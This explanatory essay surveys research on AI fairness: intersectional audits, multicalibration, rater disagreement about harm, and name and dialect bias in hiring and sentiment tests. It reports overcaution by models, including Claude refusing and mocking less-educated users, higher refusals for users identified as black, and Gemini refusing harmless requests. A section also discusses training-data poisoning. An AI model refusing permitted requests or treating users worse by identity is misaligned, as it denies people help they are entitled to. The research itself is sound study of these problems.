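Even five traits with four values each make 1,024 groups, before counting the model's different uses. Suppose an auditor tests a loan model on 100,000 people spread evenly over these groups, and a fifth of each group would default. Each group then has about 98 people, of whom about 78 would repay. If the model's underlying false positive rate is 5% in every group, about 40 groups will show a rate of 10% or more by chance. In practice, group sizes are also very uneven. If 10% of people share each of a person's five traits, and the traits are unrelated, only one person in 100,000 has that combination.

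Testing one trait at a time takes less work, but it can miss serious bias. Suppose there are equal numbers of young women, old women, young men and old men. A model that approves every young woman and every old man, and refuses everyone else, would still approve half of each sex and half of each age group.

*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters for language models by adding more traits to existing test questions that mention only one. It put the resulting 479,066 questions to ten models. In one question, a woman who is good at science wants to major in maths, and a man wants to switch from computer science to film. Asked who wanted to study a technical subject, a model correctly picked the woman, but it picked the man when the question also described both as Asian.

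Adding a trait sometimes helped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.47 out of 1 at recognising biased passages about gender, 0.35 when the people in them were white and 0.64 when they were black. The added words seem to matter, not just the length of the sentence. In a related task, adding "standing" changed the average score of five models by less than 0.01, while adding "Black" changed it by 0.10. The questions are artificial, and no one group always did worse, but an auditor could not have predicted the results for combined traits from those for single traits.

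A model's fairness also depends on how it is used. *Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective* (Yanaka, He and colleagues, 2025) found that the same combination of traits could lead to different biased answers in different contexts. To measure fairness in court cases alone, *LLMs on Trial* (Clarke and Shen, 2025) used 65 labels with 161 possible values and 177,100 sets of case facts.

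### Calibration for overlapping groups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration, which partly addresses the problem of having many groups. It requires scores to be calibrated in many overlapping groups at once. Suppose 200 loan applicants have a score of 0.5, and 100 of them default. The score is right for the 200 as a whole, but 80 of the 100 renters among them default, compared with 20 of the 100 others. Changing the scores to 0.8 for renters and 0.2 for the rest makes them correct for both groups. An algorithm can repeat this correction for any group it finds with a large gap between scores and outcomes, until no such group is left.

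Unlike equal error rates, these demands can always be met together, however many groups there are, because scores equal to each person's true probability would meet them all. The corrections also make the scores more accurate. Even so, companies were slow to adopt multicalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to earlier methods that made engineers name the groups by hand, did not scale, or risked harming other measures of performance. The paper's own method now runs in hundreds of models at Meta.

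Multicalibration does not remove differences in error rates between groups, and it needs a true outcome to compare with the score. An essay has no such outcome, but the statement "this answer contains an invented fact" is either true or false. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses multicalibration to predict such properties of a model's answers, with groups such as questions about medicine. If the predictor works, about 30% of the answers it gives a 30% chance of containing an invented fact will contain one, both overall and among medical questions. Speakers of a less common language might still get more invented facts than other users, even with accurate warnings.

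### Fair parts and unfair wholes

A chatbot is usually several models and filters working together, and testing each part separately can miss unfairness in the whole system. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, use the example of a student who needs both a college place and enough financial aid. Suppose the admissions check passes half of group A and half of group B, and so does the aid check. In group A, the same students pass both, so 50% can attend. In group B, the two results are independent, so only 25% can. Each check meets demographic parity, but students in group A are twice as likely to be able to attend.

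Competition between parts of a system can also make its results unfair. For example, an advertiser might bid to show a job ad half of the time to each of two equally qualified people. A seller of household goods bids for the first person 80% of the time and the second 20%, and always wins when both bid. The first person then sees the job ad 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time, and the second sees it 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time. If the job advertiser responds by bidding more for all women, it may reach women and men equally often overall but still miss new mothers, for whom the seller pays most.

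Dwork and Ilvento propose a remedy for this case. The website picks one of the advertisers at random, ignoring who the visitor is, and then lets that advertiser decide whether to show its ad. With a fair coin, each person sees the job ad 25% of the time. However, the ad space stays empty more often.

Some failures of parity in a combined system are harmless. Suppose two colleges independently give every student in group B a 75% chance of admission. In group A, half the students have a 50% chance at each college and the other half are certain to get in, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies to both colleges, a student in group B has a 93.75% chance of getting at least one place, compared with an average of 87.5% in group A. Parity fails, although the students' chances are all closer together than with one application. An auditor therefore has to decide which outcome matters, such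 as getting into at least one college, and measure it across the whole system.

An auditor may not know how a chatbot's parts interact. When Google's Gemini drew historical figures with the wrong race in 2024, outsiders could not easily tell how their prompts had led to the images. Dwork and Ilvento show that certifying each part separately proves little about whether the whole system is fair, but a company that controls the whole system can test it and sometimes repair it.

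### Models trained on everyone's data

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that a large model cannot be highly accurate and also offer strong safety guarantees if it learns from very different people. This sounds like Solaiman's conclusion, but by safety they mean that a model does not leak its users' private data and resists poisoning, in which people plant harmful material in the training data.

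Training repeatedly averages the changes that many users' data imply for the model, so the argument begins with averages. Suppose 100 users each send a number between −1 and 1, and up to ten may be lying. Ninety send −1 and ten send 1. If the ten who sent 1 are lying, the honest average is −1. If ten of those who sent −1 are lying, it is about −0.78. The submitted numbers are the same in both cases, so any method of estimating the honest average must be off by at least 0.11 in one of them. If honest users always sent similar numbers, false ones would either stand out or have little effect on the estimate.

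The ten unusual users might be vandals or speakers of a minority dialect. Discarding unusual data stops the vandals but also removes the dialect from the model.

A second theorem concerns privacy, which here means that removing one user's data should barely change the model. This requirement makes some error unavoidable, and the error grows with the number of parameters (the model's weights) and shrinks with the number of users. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that a model that is both private and accurate would need far more users than parameters, which is impossible for a model with trillions of parameters.

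How much this proves about real models depends on several assumptions:

- *The worst case.* The theorems say that some set of user data defeats every method. Ordinary data may be much easier to handle.
- *The scale of disagreement.* With a trillion parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that the squared error cannot fall below a million. That sounds enormous, but they also assume that users' contributions can be about a million units long. The error is about a thousand units, or 0.1% of that.
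- *The step from averages to training.* They cite a proof that poisoned data can do as much damage as tampering with the training steps directly, but it covers simpler models and needs mathematical conditions that large neural networks do not meet.
- *The source of the data.* They assume developers need unfiltered text from users, because a billion people writing 300 words a day produce about a hundred times as many words in a decade as all books contain. A developer who accepts a less accurate model can be more selective.

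They acknowledge that training can be made secure if most users are honest and each supplies plenty of similar data. Their result is therefore evidence of a trade-off between accuracy, security and learning from varied people, but it does not show that an accurate model must harm some group.

### Whether a capable model could choose the right standard

Anthis and colleagues say that they did not develop their argument mathematically, and that new frameworks might avoid the problems they describe. They also leave open how far real models can partly satisfy fairness measures. This is a large gap, because Bell and colleagues found the conflicts between measures much easier to resolve once they allowed small differences. Anthis and colleagues also suggest a possible solution, which is that a capable model might one day follow a general instruction to apply whatever standard of fairness suits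 the context.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) used 16,000 questions to test whether models can tell when groups should be treated differently. In half of the questions, the right answer treats two groups differently. For example, a synagogue may consider only Reform Jews for director, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. In the other half, the groups should be treated alike. Among ten models from 2024, those with more general knowledge were better at distinguishing the two kinds of question, but no better at spotting differences that mattered. Telling a model to be unbiased usually made it worse at spotting them. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation denied it after being given this instruction.

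In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, used four sets of these questions to separate choosing a standard from applying it. The model first had to say whether a case called for equal or different treatment, and then answer the question. In other runs, the researchers replaced the model's choice with the correct one or the wrong one. These are the shares of correct answers from GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model among the ten they tested:

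| Subject of the questions | Asked directly | Own choice of standard | Given the correct standard | Given the wrong standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 57% | 69% | 73% | 67% |
| Offensive phrases | 60% | 69% | 69% | 68% |
| Affirmative action | 60% | 52% | 86% | 27% |
| Cultural appropriation | 68% | 61% | 82% | 50% |

On the affirmative action test set, GPT-5.6 Luna could apply a standard fairly well but was poor at choosing one. It called for different treatment in 97% of cases, though only half needed it. All ten models did better on this set and the cultural appropriation set when given the correct standard. On the other two sets, the standard made little difference to GPT-5.6 Luna's results. Zhang and colleagues limited each answer to one token (a word or part of a word), which prevented the models from reasoning step by step. A model that can do so may choose better.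 The "correct" standard is also a value judgement, since many people oppose affirmative action.

Reasoning does not guarantee that a model will apply a stable standard of fairness. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) examined the written reasoning of three models that judged whether a division of goods was fair. The models mostly based their judgments on their own payoff when the question was framed as a comparison, except where nobody had reason to envy anyone else's share. With a threshold framing, they more often used proportional shares or the absence of envy as criteria. Different information can justify some change in standards, but a change of wording alone is a poor reason for one.

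Newer models may not be fairer. Across the 16 models that Clarke and Shen tested on court cases, neither size nor release date had a significant effect on fairness. For now, it is more dependable to state a fairness standard and run a context-specific evaluation, which tests the model on a real use with the people it affects. A developer who releases a model to everyone cannot do this for every hospital, though a hospital can do it for its own patients.

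## How far groups disagree about what is harmful

A hospital that tests a chatbot on its own patients still needs somebody to decide which answers are harmful. Developers usually give this job to raters, people paid to read a model's outputs and label them safe or unsafe under written guidelines. Several raters judge each output, and the developer merges their labels into one, often by majority vote. The developer uses the merged labels to train the model or the filters around it, and to measure how often the model produces unsafe outputs. If groups disagree about what is harmful, the merging method determines whose judgments the developer uses.

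Suppose 100 people rate three chatbot answers, and 20 of them belong to a religious minority:

| Answer | Flags from the minority (20 people) | Flags from everyone else (80 people) | Total flags | Label by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke about a religious fast | 18 | 8 | 26 | Safe |
| A blunt remark about dieting | 5 | 21 | 26 | Safe |
| Instructions for poisoning a neighbour | 20 | 78 | 98 | Unsafe |

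The joke and the remark get the same number of objections and the same label, but nine in ten of the minority object to the joke, while about a quarter of each group objects to the remark. A developer who keeps only the totals cannot see this difference. Real panels are also much smaller, usually three to five raters per conversation according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). About a third of five-person panels drawn at random from these 100 people would include nobody from the minority.

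### What the rating studies found

DICES was an early attempt to collect enough ratings to see such patterns. In its main part, 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. They recorded a rater as judging a conversation unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias and similar problems.

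The majority vote of these raters differed from an in-house safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened in only 4%. So a more varied pool does not necessarily produce stricter labels, at least when a majority vote decides them. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design.

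The DIVE dataset contains 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts, rated for harm by 637 people from 30 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) found that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White rater. For the youngest generation compared with the oldest, it was 0.503, which is statistically significant but makes no practical difference. When raters were asked how harmful *other* people would find the image, the probabilities fell to 0.52 for women compared with men and 0.53 for Black raters compared with White raters.

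Small average differences between groups can still change labels. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five drawn from one group and compared them with panels drawn from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each tended to flag 24 to 28, or about 6%, that the other panels passed. The researchers deliberately favoured images on which trained raters had split, so the share among ordinary images is probably lower.

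Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, and also trained models on the ratings of different groups. Men's toxicity ratings were 18% lower than women's, while age, political views and ethnicity had no significant effect. Conservatives rated emotional awareness 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated it 44% higher than White participants did, while sex and age had no significant effect.

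Some of the disagreement between groups carried over to models trained on their ratings. Across seven models, training on women's ratings made output about 3 percentage points less toxic than training on men's. Training on the ratings of liberals rather than conservatives, or of White rather than Black participants, raised emotional awareness by about 5 points.

How the ratings were combined mattered more. Training on every individual rating cut the toxicity score by 0.24, compared with 0.16 for majority vote. Averaging the ratings cut it by 0.23, so majority vote seems to do worse because it discards minority ratings, rather than because it merges ratings. However, the outputs were scored by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time, so its own biases may have affected the scores.

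### Differences between cultures

Most raters in these studies live in rich Western countries. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found only eight safety datasets that record both the raters' demographics and where they come from. They sorted the raters' countries into cultural zones, such as Latin America or Confucian countries, using a long-running international survey of values.

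In six of the eight datasets, knowing a rater's zone improved predictions of their ratings even after accounting for age, sex and, where recorded, ethnicity. It did not help in DIVE, or in a hate speech dataset where 97% of the raters came from a single zone. Demographics alone had no significant effect in two of the eight datasets.

To see how often culture might change a label, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four blocs, based on whether their people lean traditional or secular and whether they prioritize survival or self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if exactly one bloc would probably consider it unsafe. About 10% of items qualified. One was a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from the traditional, self-expressive bloc considered it harmful, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive bloc did. Another item praised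 Uganda for "fighting back" against homosexuality. It was flagged by 11 of 15 raters from the secular, self-expressive bloc, compared with one of five from the secular, survival-oriented bloc.

The 10% probably includes some chance splits. Under their formula, an item rated by only two blocs counts toward the 10% if all three raters in one bloc object and one of three objects in the other. A stricter cutoff lowers the share to about 3%. But chance doesn't explain all the splits. In the DICES conversations they analysed, 107 of the 130 sensitive ones were unsafe only for the traditional, survival-oriented bloc, whereas random splits should have gone both ways about equally.

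### Group membership, values and noise

Two raters may disagree for reasons unrelated to the groups they belong to. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disagreements caused by misunderstanding the task, by guidelines with more than one reasonable reading, and by differences in values. For example, a rater told to judge only the chatbot's reply may mistakenly judge the user's question too. A ban on "offensive language" doesn't specify whether a history lesson may quote a slur. Better training helps reduce misunderstandings and clearer wording helps reduce ambiguity, but neither makes people share values. The categories overlap, because whoever clarifies the ban has to make a value judgment about whether quoting a slur is acceptable.

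Two studies estimated how much of the variation in ratings is due to the raters. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 people in the United States and India, including those in DICES. The table also includes average figures from Saakyan and colleagues, which cover only how strict a rater is in general.

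| Study | Possible explanation | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Features of the request, such as a risk to children | 27% of variation in ratings |
| Li and colleagues | Raters' demographic and psychological traits | 2.3% of variation in ratings |
| Li and colleagues | The same traits and their combinations | 6.9% of variation in ratings |
| *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* | Which person rated which conversation | 59% of variation in ratings |
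| Saakyan and colleagues | Age, sex and ethnicity | 5% of differences in strictness |
| Saakyan and colleagues | Cultural zone | 5% of differences in strictness |

These shares come from different models and do not add up to 100%. Still, what people were rating mattered far more than their recorded traits. In PluriHarms, education, sex, political views and experience of online abuse predicted ratings on their own, while race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not.

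Adding demographics to the model that accounted for 59% raised the figure only to 60%. This small increase is weak evidence either way about whether demographics matter, because the model already gave each rater a personal baseline, which includes whatever their sex or race contributes. A model with only demographics and the phase of data collection accounted for 28%, but the phases differed in both raters and conversations, so the 28% can't be attributed to demographics alone.

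In a dataset of offensive Reddit comments, 262 people supplied about 13,000 ratings. An analysis that treats these ratings as independent opinions can mistake a few strict individuals for a strict group. To account for this, *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) gave each rater a personal baseline. No trait then had a clear effect of its own, though an earlier study had found such effects in this dataset. The same happened in a dataset on hate speech. The method pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero, so small group differences may still exist in both datasets.

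Raters' values predicted their ratings somewhat better than group membership did. In a dataset with raters from many countries, who were randomly split into two halves, only "care" had a clear effect of its own in both halves. Care is the importance a person attaches to protecting vulnerable people from harm. In another dataset, the best predictors were whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether they wanted it removed. This second result explains little, because someone who wants a comment removed has more or less already called it toxic.

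Group membership affects how raters judge particular content more than how strict they are in general. Maurer and colleagues found that hateful words affected older raters' judgements more than younger raters', and that conservatives became more lenient with age while liberals became stricter. In the DICES analysis, Asian women reported fewer safety problems than Asian men, but White women reported more than White men. Averaging over all raters would hide many of these differences. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined comments that split raters into opposing camps and found that ethnicity and sex were consistent causes.

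It is unclear how much of the disagreement is noise. The 41% of variation that the DICES model left unexplained includes both carelessness and each person's own reaction to a particular conversation. Asking the same people to rate the same items twice would help separate the two. There is some evidence that group effects are unstable. When Maurer and colleagues split 4,309 raters into two demographically similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

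### Language models as stand-in raters

Human ratings are expensive, so developers increasingly use language models instead. In principle, one model could stand in for raters from several groups at almost no cost. Rastogi and colleagues tested this by prompting a small version of Google's Gemma to answer as, for example, an Asian woman of a certain generation. The correlation between its scores and those of real raters from the group was only 0.23, compared with 0.02 when the prompt left out the demographic details.

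Saakyan and colleagues asked four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to predict whether each cultural bloc would consider an item unsafe. On the dataset that covered all four blocs, the models did not consistently do better than calling everything unsafe. After further training, two of them did better at distinguishing items that divide the blocs from items that all blocs consider safe. A developer could use such a model to decide which items most need a varied human panel.

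These were small models, and the best ones in late 2026 may do better. But if traits explain only a few percent of the variation in ratings, no model can learn much about someone's individual judgement from a description of their traits. Examples of a person's own ratings are more informative. With 100 of them, GPT-5 predicted the same person's other ratings in PluriHarms with an average error of about 20 points out of 100, compared with about 26 when it had only the average ratings of the whole pool.

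Using models in place of human raters also makes mistakes hard to notice. Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, had three language models rate prompts paired with demographic profiles, without collecting new human ratings. The models' scores varied little between profiles, which Naseem and colleagues count as a sign of robustness, but this could equally mean that the models ignore differences that real people would report. Another problem is that the profiles come from DICES, where they describe the people who *rated* a conversation, but the new benchmark treats them as the background of the prompt.

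### Which harms people agree on

The ratings in PluriHarms partly support the idea that people disagree about borderline content but agree about severe harm. If that is true, a system could be safe by everyone's standards only for the worst harms. Raters disagreed most about requests that a language model had written to be between 0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from harmless (0) to plainly harmful (1), so the disagreement extends well into content that many people consider harmful. One of the divisive requests asked which objects academic papers most often document in cases of self-harm. The evidence for agreement about the most severe harms is limited, since the study allotted only about 3% of its prompts, four or five in all, to the two most harmful levels.

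Better evidence comes from one of the datasets that Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed, in which 1,400 people from eight countries, including Brazil, Egypt, India and Vietnam, rated the severity of 66 harmful topics. The usual rule treats any score above "completely safe" as unsafe, and under it every topic counted as unsafe. Even with a higher bar, the blocs disagreed on only two of the 66. But people agree more easily about a topic than about a particular answer, so people who all condemn self-harm may still disagree about the question on academic papers.

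The data therefore give some support to a common standard for severe harms, though a developer would still have to build a system that meets it. For borderline content, blocking whatever any group flags can fail to satisfy everyone, because outsiders sometimes see harm where the people concerned do not. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared ratings by members of targeted groups with ratings by outsiders. Outsiders more often missed harm in content about Asians, but for content about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, they more often objected to things that members of the group considered harmless.

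## How current models treat different groups, and what corrections cost

If outsiders object to more posts than a group's own members do, a filter trained on the outsiders' labels will block harmless posts by the people it is supposed to protect. People discover side effects like this only by testing the finished model. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that a few gaps between groups have nearly closed and some have reversed. Bias against dialect speakers has been harder to remove, and several corrections made for one group have harmed another.

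### Names on job applications

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of candidates for each. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white one. For each candidate, the model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. They ran a similar comparison of men and women on 13 of the models.

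For five of the models, these are the gaps in the share of candidates invited, in percentage points:

| Model | White minus black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by slightly more than large US companies had in an earlier field experiment (1.6 points). None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured black names, and the largest gap was 3.01 points, in Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 12 later models tested on sex, ten favoured women, with a gap of 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

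Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to align their models first pushed the models past equal treatment, into favouring black or female candidates, and then brought them back towards it. The results fit this explanation but can't confirm it, since the study includes only one model from 2023 and the models differ in many other ways. The researchers consider this preference no fairer than the reverse.

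The average gap also understates how often a name matters. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15%. About 2,180 of these favoured the black candidate and 1,460 the white one, so most cancel out in the average. Some of the differences may not be due to race, because two white names might also have produced different answers. Gemma 4 31B gave different answers in only 2% of pairs.

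The wording of the task may also affect a model's ratings. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that scoring in favour of women is widespread among current models, but it also discusses a study in which ChatGPT's ratings of candidates reflected the gendered language of job advertisements. An employer who tests a model with one advertisement may therefore learn little about how it will rate candidates when given others.

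A user's name can also affect a model's replies in ordinary conversations. OpenAI tests its GPT-5.6 models by having a user introduce themselves as, say, Brian or Ashley and then ask for something like a fairy tale. An older model, GPT-4o, rates whether the replies differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. The test has more than 600 prompts, chosen because GPT-4o mini often gave biased answers to them. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times harder than normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in normal use. The test covers only male and female names, and prompts that exposed an old model's stereotypes may miss those of a new one.

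### Dialect

Developers know to test for bias about names, but a person's way of writing can also suggest their race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race (*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, 2024). In one experiment, the writer was on trial and the tweet was the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7% of the time for tweets in African American English and 62.1% for tweets in standard English. When the crime was murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

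When a prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated them only with positive traits. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. GPT-3.5 expressed more positive stereotypes about African Americans when they were named, but its judgements of people who used African American English had not clearly changed. Larger models understood the dialect better than small ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. A developer who tested only for overt racism would have concluded that the models were becoming less racist.

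Even open stereotypes can be negative. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same kind of test and found unfavourable associations with African Americans in every model it tested when the prompt named the group.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three later models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The models rated 2,019 tweets in African American English and their standard English equivalents on 12 traits, including intelligence and rudeness. All three rated the standard versions as more articulate, with a medium effect size of about 0.6 to 0.7.

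In these tests, the models rated one tweet at a time. When DeepSeek-V3 was given both versions together, its effect sizes grew by 52% on average, and most gaps in the other two models grew as well. An employer may ask a model to rank job applicants, and a model that looks acceptable when it scores them one by one could be much more biased when it compares them.

Dialect also affects what models write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, on tweets by African American users. For a tweet that began "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered this preference for standard English most strongly. A model that edits someone's writing this way replaces their voice with a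 more standard one.

The same six models also judged whether each tweet was positive, negative or neutral. Their answers changed for 15% to 53% of the tweets when a translation into standard English replaced the original. Poor translations explain little of this for Gemma 3, whose answers still changed for 13% of the tweets whose translations passed a stricter check.

The models in both 2026 studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the best current models may do better. But dialect bias has outlasted the preference for white names. Llama 3.1 8B favoured black names in the hiring test more than any other model did, yet it rated African American English as less articulate.

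### Languages and vulnerable users

Refusals of medical questions have become rare in every language that *HealMed* (2026) tested. It put 400 open-ended medical questions to four models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English, but six in Swahili and eight in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused two of the 3,600 questions across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. A model that never refuses may still give worse answers in Zulu than in English.

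*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) studied 23 languages and found that models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with less training text. In most of the languages, the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Much of the information needed for a refusal was therefore present but often did not lead to one, so poorer understanding of these languages does not fully explain the gap.

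Models may also treat users differently based on what users reveal about themselves. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with a short user biography before each question. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers. Accuracy fell most for users in both groups.

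Claude refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. When it refused less educated users, it was condescending or mocking 44% of the time, and some replies imitated broken English. It also refused to answer questions about topics such as women's health and Judaism for less educated users from Iran or Russia, though it answered the same questions for others.

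These are old models, and the biographies were more heavy-handed than most people's descriptions of themselves. But chatbots now remember details from earlier conversations, so the problem can arise even if users don't introduce themselves each time.

A more recent test suggests that stating one's identity can still make answers worse. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some runs, the user said he was a black, white or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no biography but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

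The models refused more often when the user said he was black, and their answers were less similar to the original Wikipedia text. Instructions in dialect did not have this effect, but the models answered them more negatively, especially about politics and religion. Haq and Saldías drafted the dialect instructions with a language model and checked them against reference works, so the results may not hold for how people actually write. Still, the same group could face needless refusals in one situation and harsher content in another.

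### How corrections shift harm

Developers can correct a model at several stages. Before training, they remove text that an automatic filter rates as toxic or poorly written. Haq and Saldías review research which found that these filters discard a disproportionate amount of African American English. The African American English that remains makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. The filters remove some abuse, but they also leave the model with less text from which to learn the dialect.

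After this first training, developers tune the model on human ratings. They usually use a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Another study in Haq and Saldías's review found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on African American English and often scored mainstream English higher. Tuning can then push the main model away from the dialect, even if no rater intended this.

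A filter on the finished model's output can misclassify words whose meaning depends on the speaker. Suppose a slur appears in 1,000 of the comments used to train the filter. It is an insult in 900 of them, and members of the targeted group use it as a friendly term among themselves in the other 100. The filter learns to treat the word as abuse, which is right 90% of the time. On a forum run by the group, 95 of 100 uses might be friendly, and the filter would block all 95 even though it looked accurate in testing.

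Detoxification methods make a language model less likely to produce toxic text, but they can also make it write worse text after prompts that are in African American English or mention minority groups. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) gave early evidence of this in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They traced the problem to misleading patterns in the toxicity data, where a dialect or the name of a group can be associated with toxic labels even when the text is harmless.

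Blocking a whole topic can do similar damage. A filter that blocks every mention of gay sex will block pornography, but also a gay man's question about HIV. People who aren't gay lose little of value, so a test on average users would show little of the harm.

A correction for one group can also change how a model treats others. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tuned three small models from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba to reduce gender bias, then tested them for bias on nine traits. The overall results improved, but they hid increases in some biases. In ambiguous cases, where the text does not give enough information for an answer, bias about physical appearance grew in all three models. Bias about sexual orientation and disability also tended to get worse.

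These spillovers can also be helpful. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested various ways of reducing one bias at a time and found that other biases sometimes shrank too. The largest improvements and the largest deteriorations both concerned religion, perhaps because models do not separate religion clearly from traits such as race.

A correction can also have mixed effects on the group it is meant to help. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give a tweet in African American English the same scores as its standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, the training narrowed the gap for some traits and widened it for others. In side-by-side comparisons, more traits got worse than better. The paper lists intelligence as improved in one place and worsened in another, so its results for individual traits are hard to rely on.

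### The Gemini images

The best-known correction that went wrong was an attempt to make AI-generated pictures more diverse. Albergotti (2024) recalls in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* that earlier image generators, including OpenAI's, had drawn criticism for showing mostly white people in professional jobs and black people in stereotypical roles. In early February 2024, Google began letting users of its Gemini chatbot create images of people, and tuned the feature to avoid this problem.

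Google's intentions were reasonable. Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, explained them in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably does not want to see people of only one ethnicity. But if the user asks for a white veterinarian, or for people in a particular historical setting, the picture should match the request.

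Users soon posted Gemini pictures of black US Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era (MPR News, 2024, *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'*). Gemini also often failed to produce pictures of white people when asked.

Conservatives accused Google of bias against white people. Eastern Mirror (2024) reported that Elon Musk called Google's programming "racist, anti-civilisational" and that India's junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, was concerned about possible violations of Indian law. The criticism spread to Gemini's written answers after it compared Musk's influence on society with Hitler's.

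By 22 February, Google had paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Raghavan published his explanation the next day, giving two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests it mistook for sensitive ones.

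On 27 February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that some of the responses had "offended our users and shown bias". He promised new product guidelines, a better launch process, and more testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

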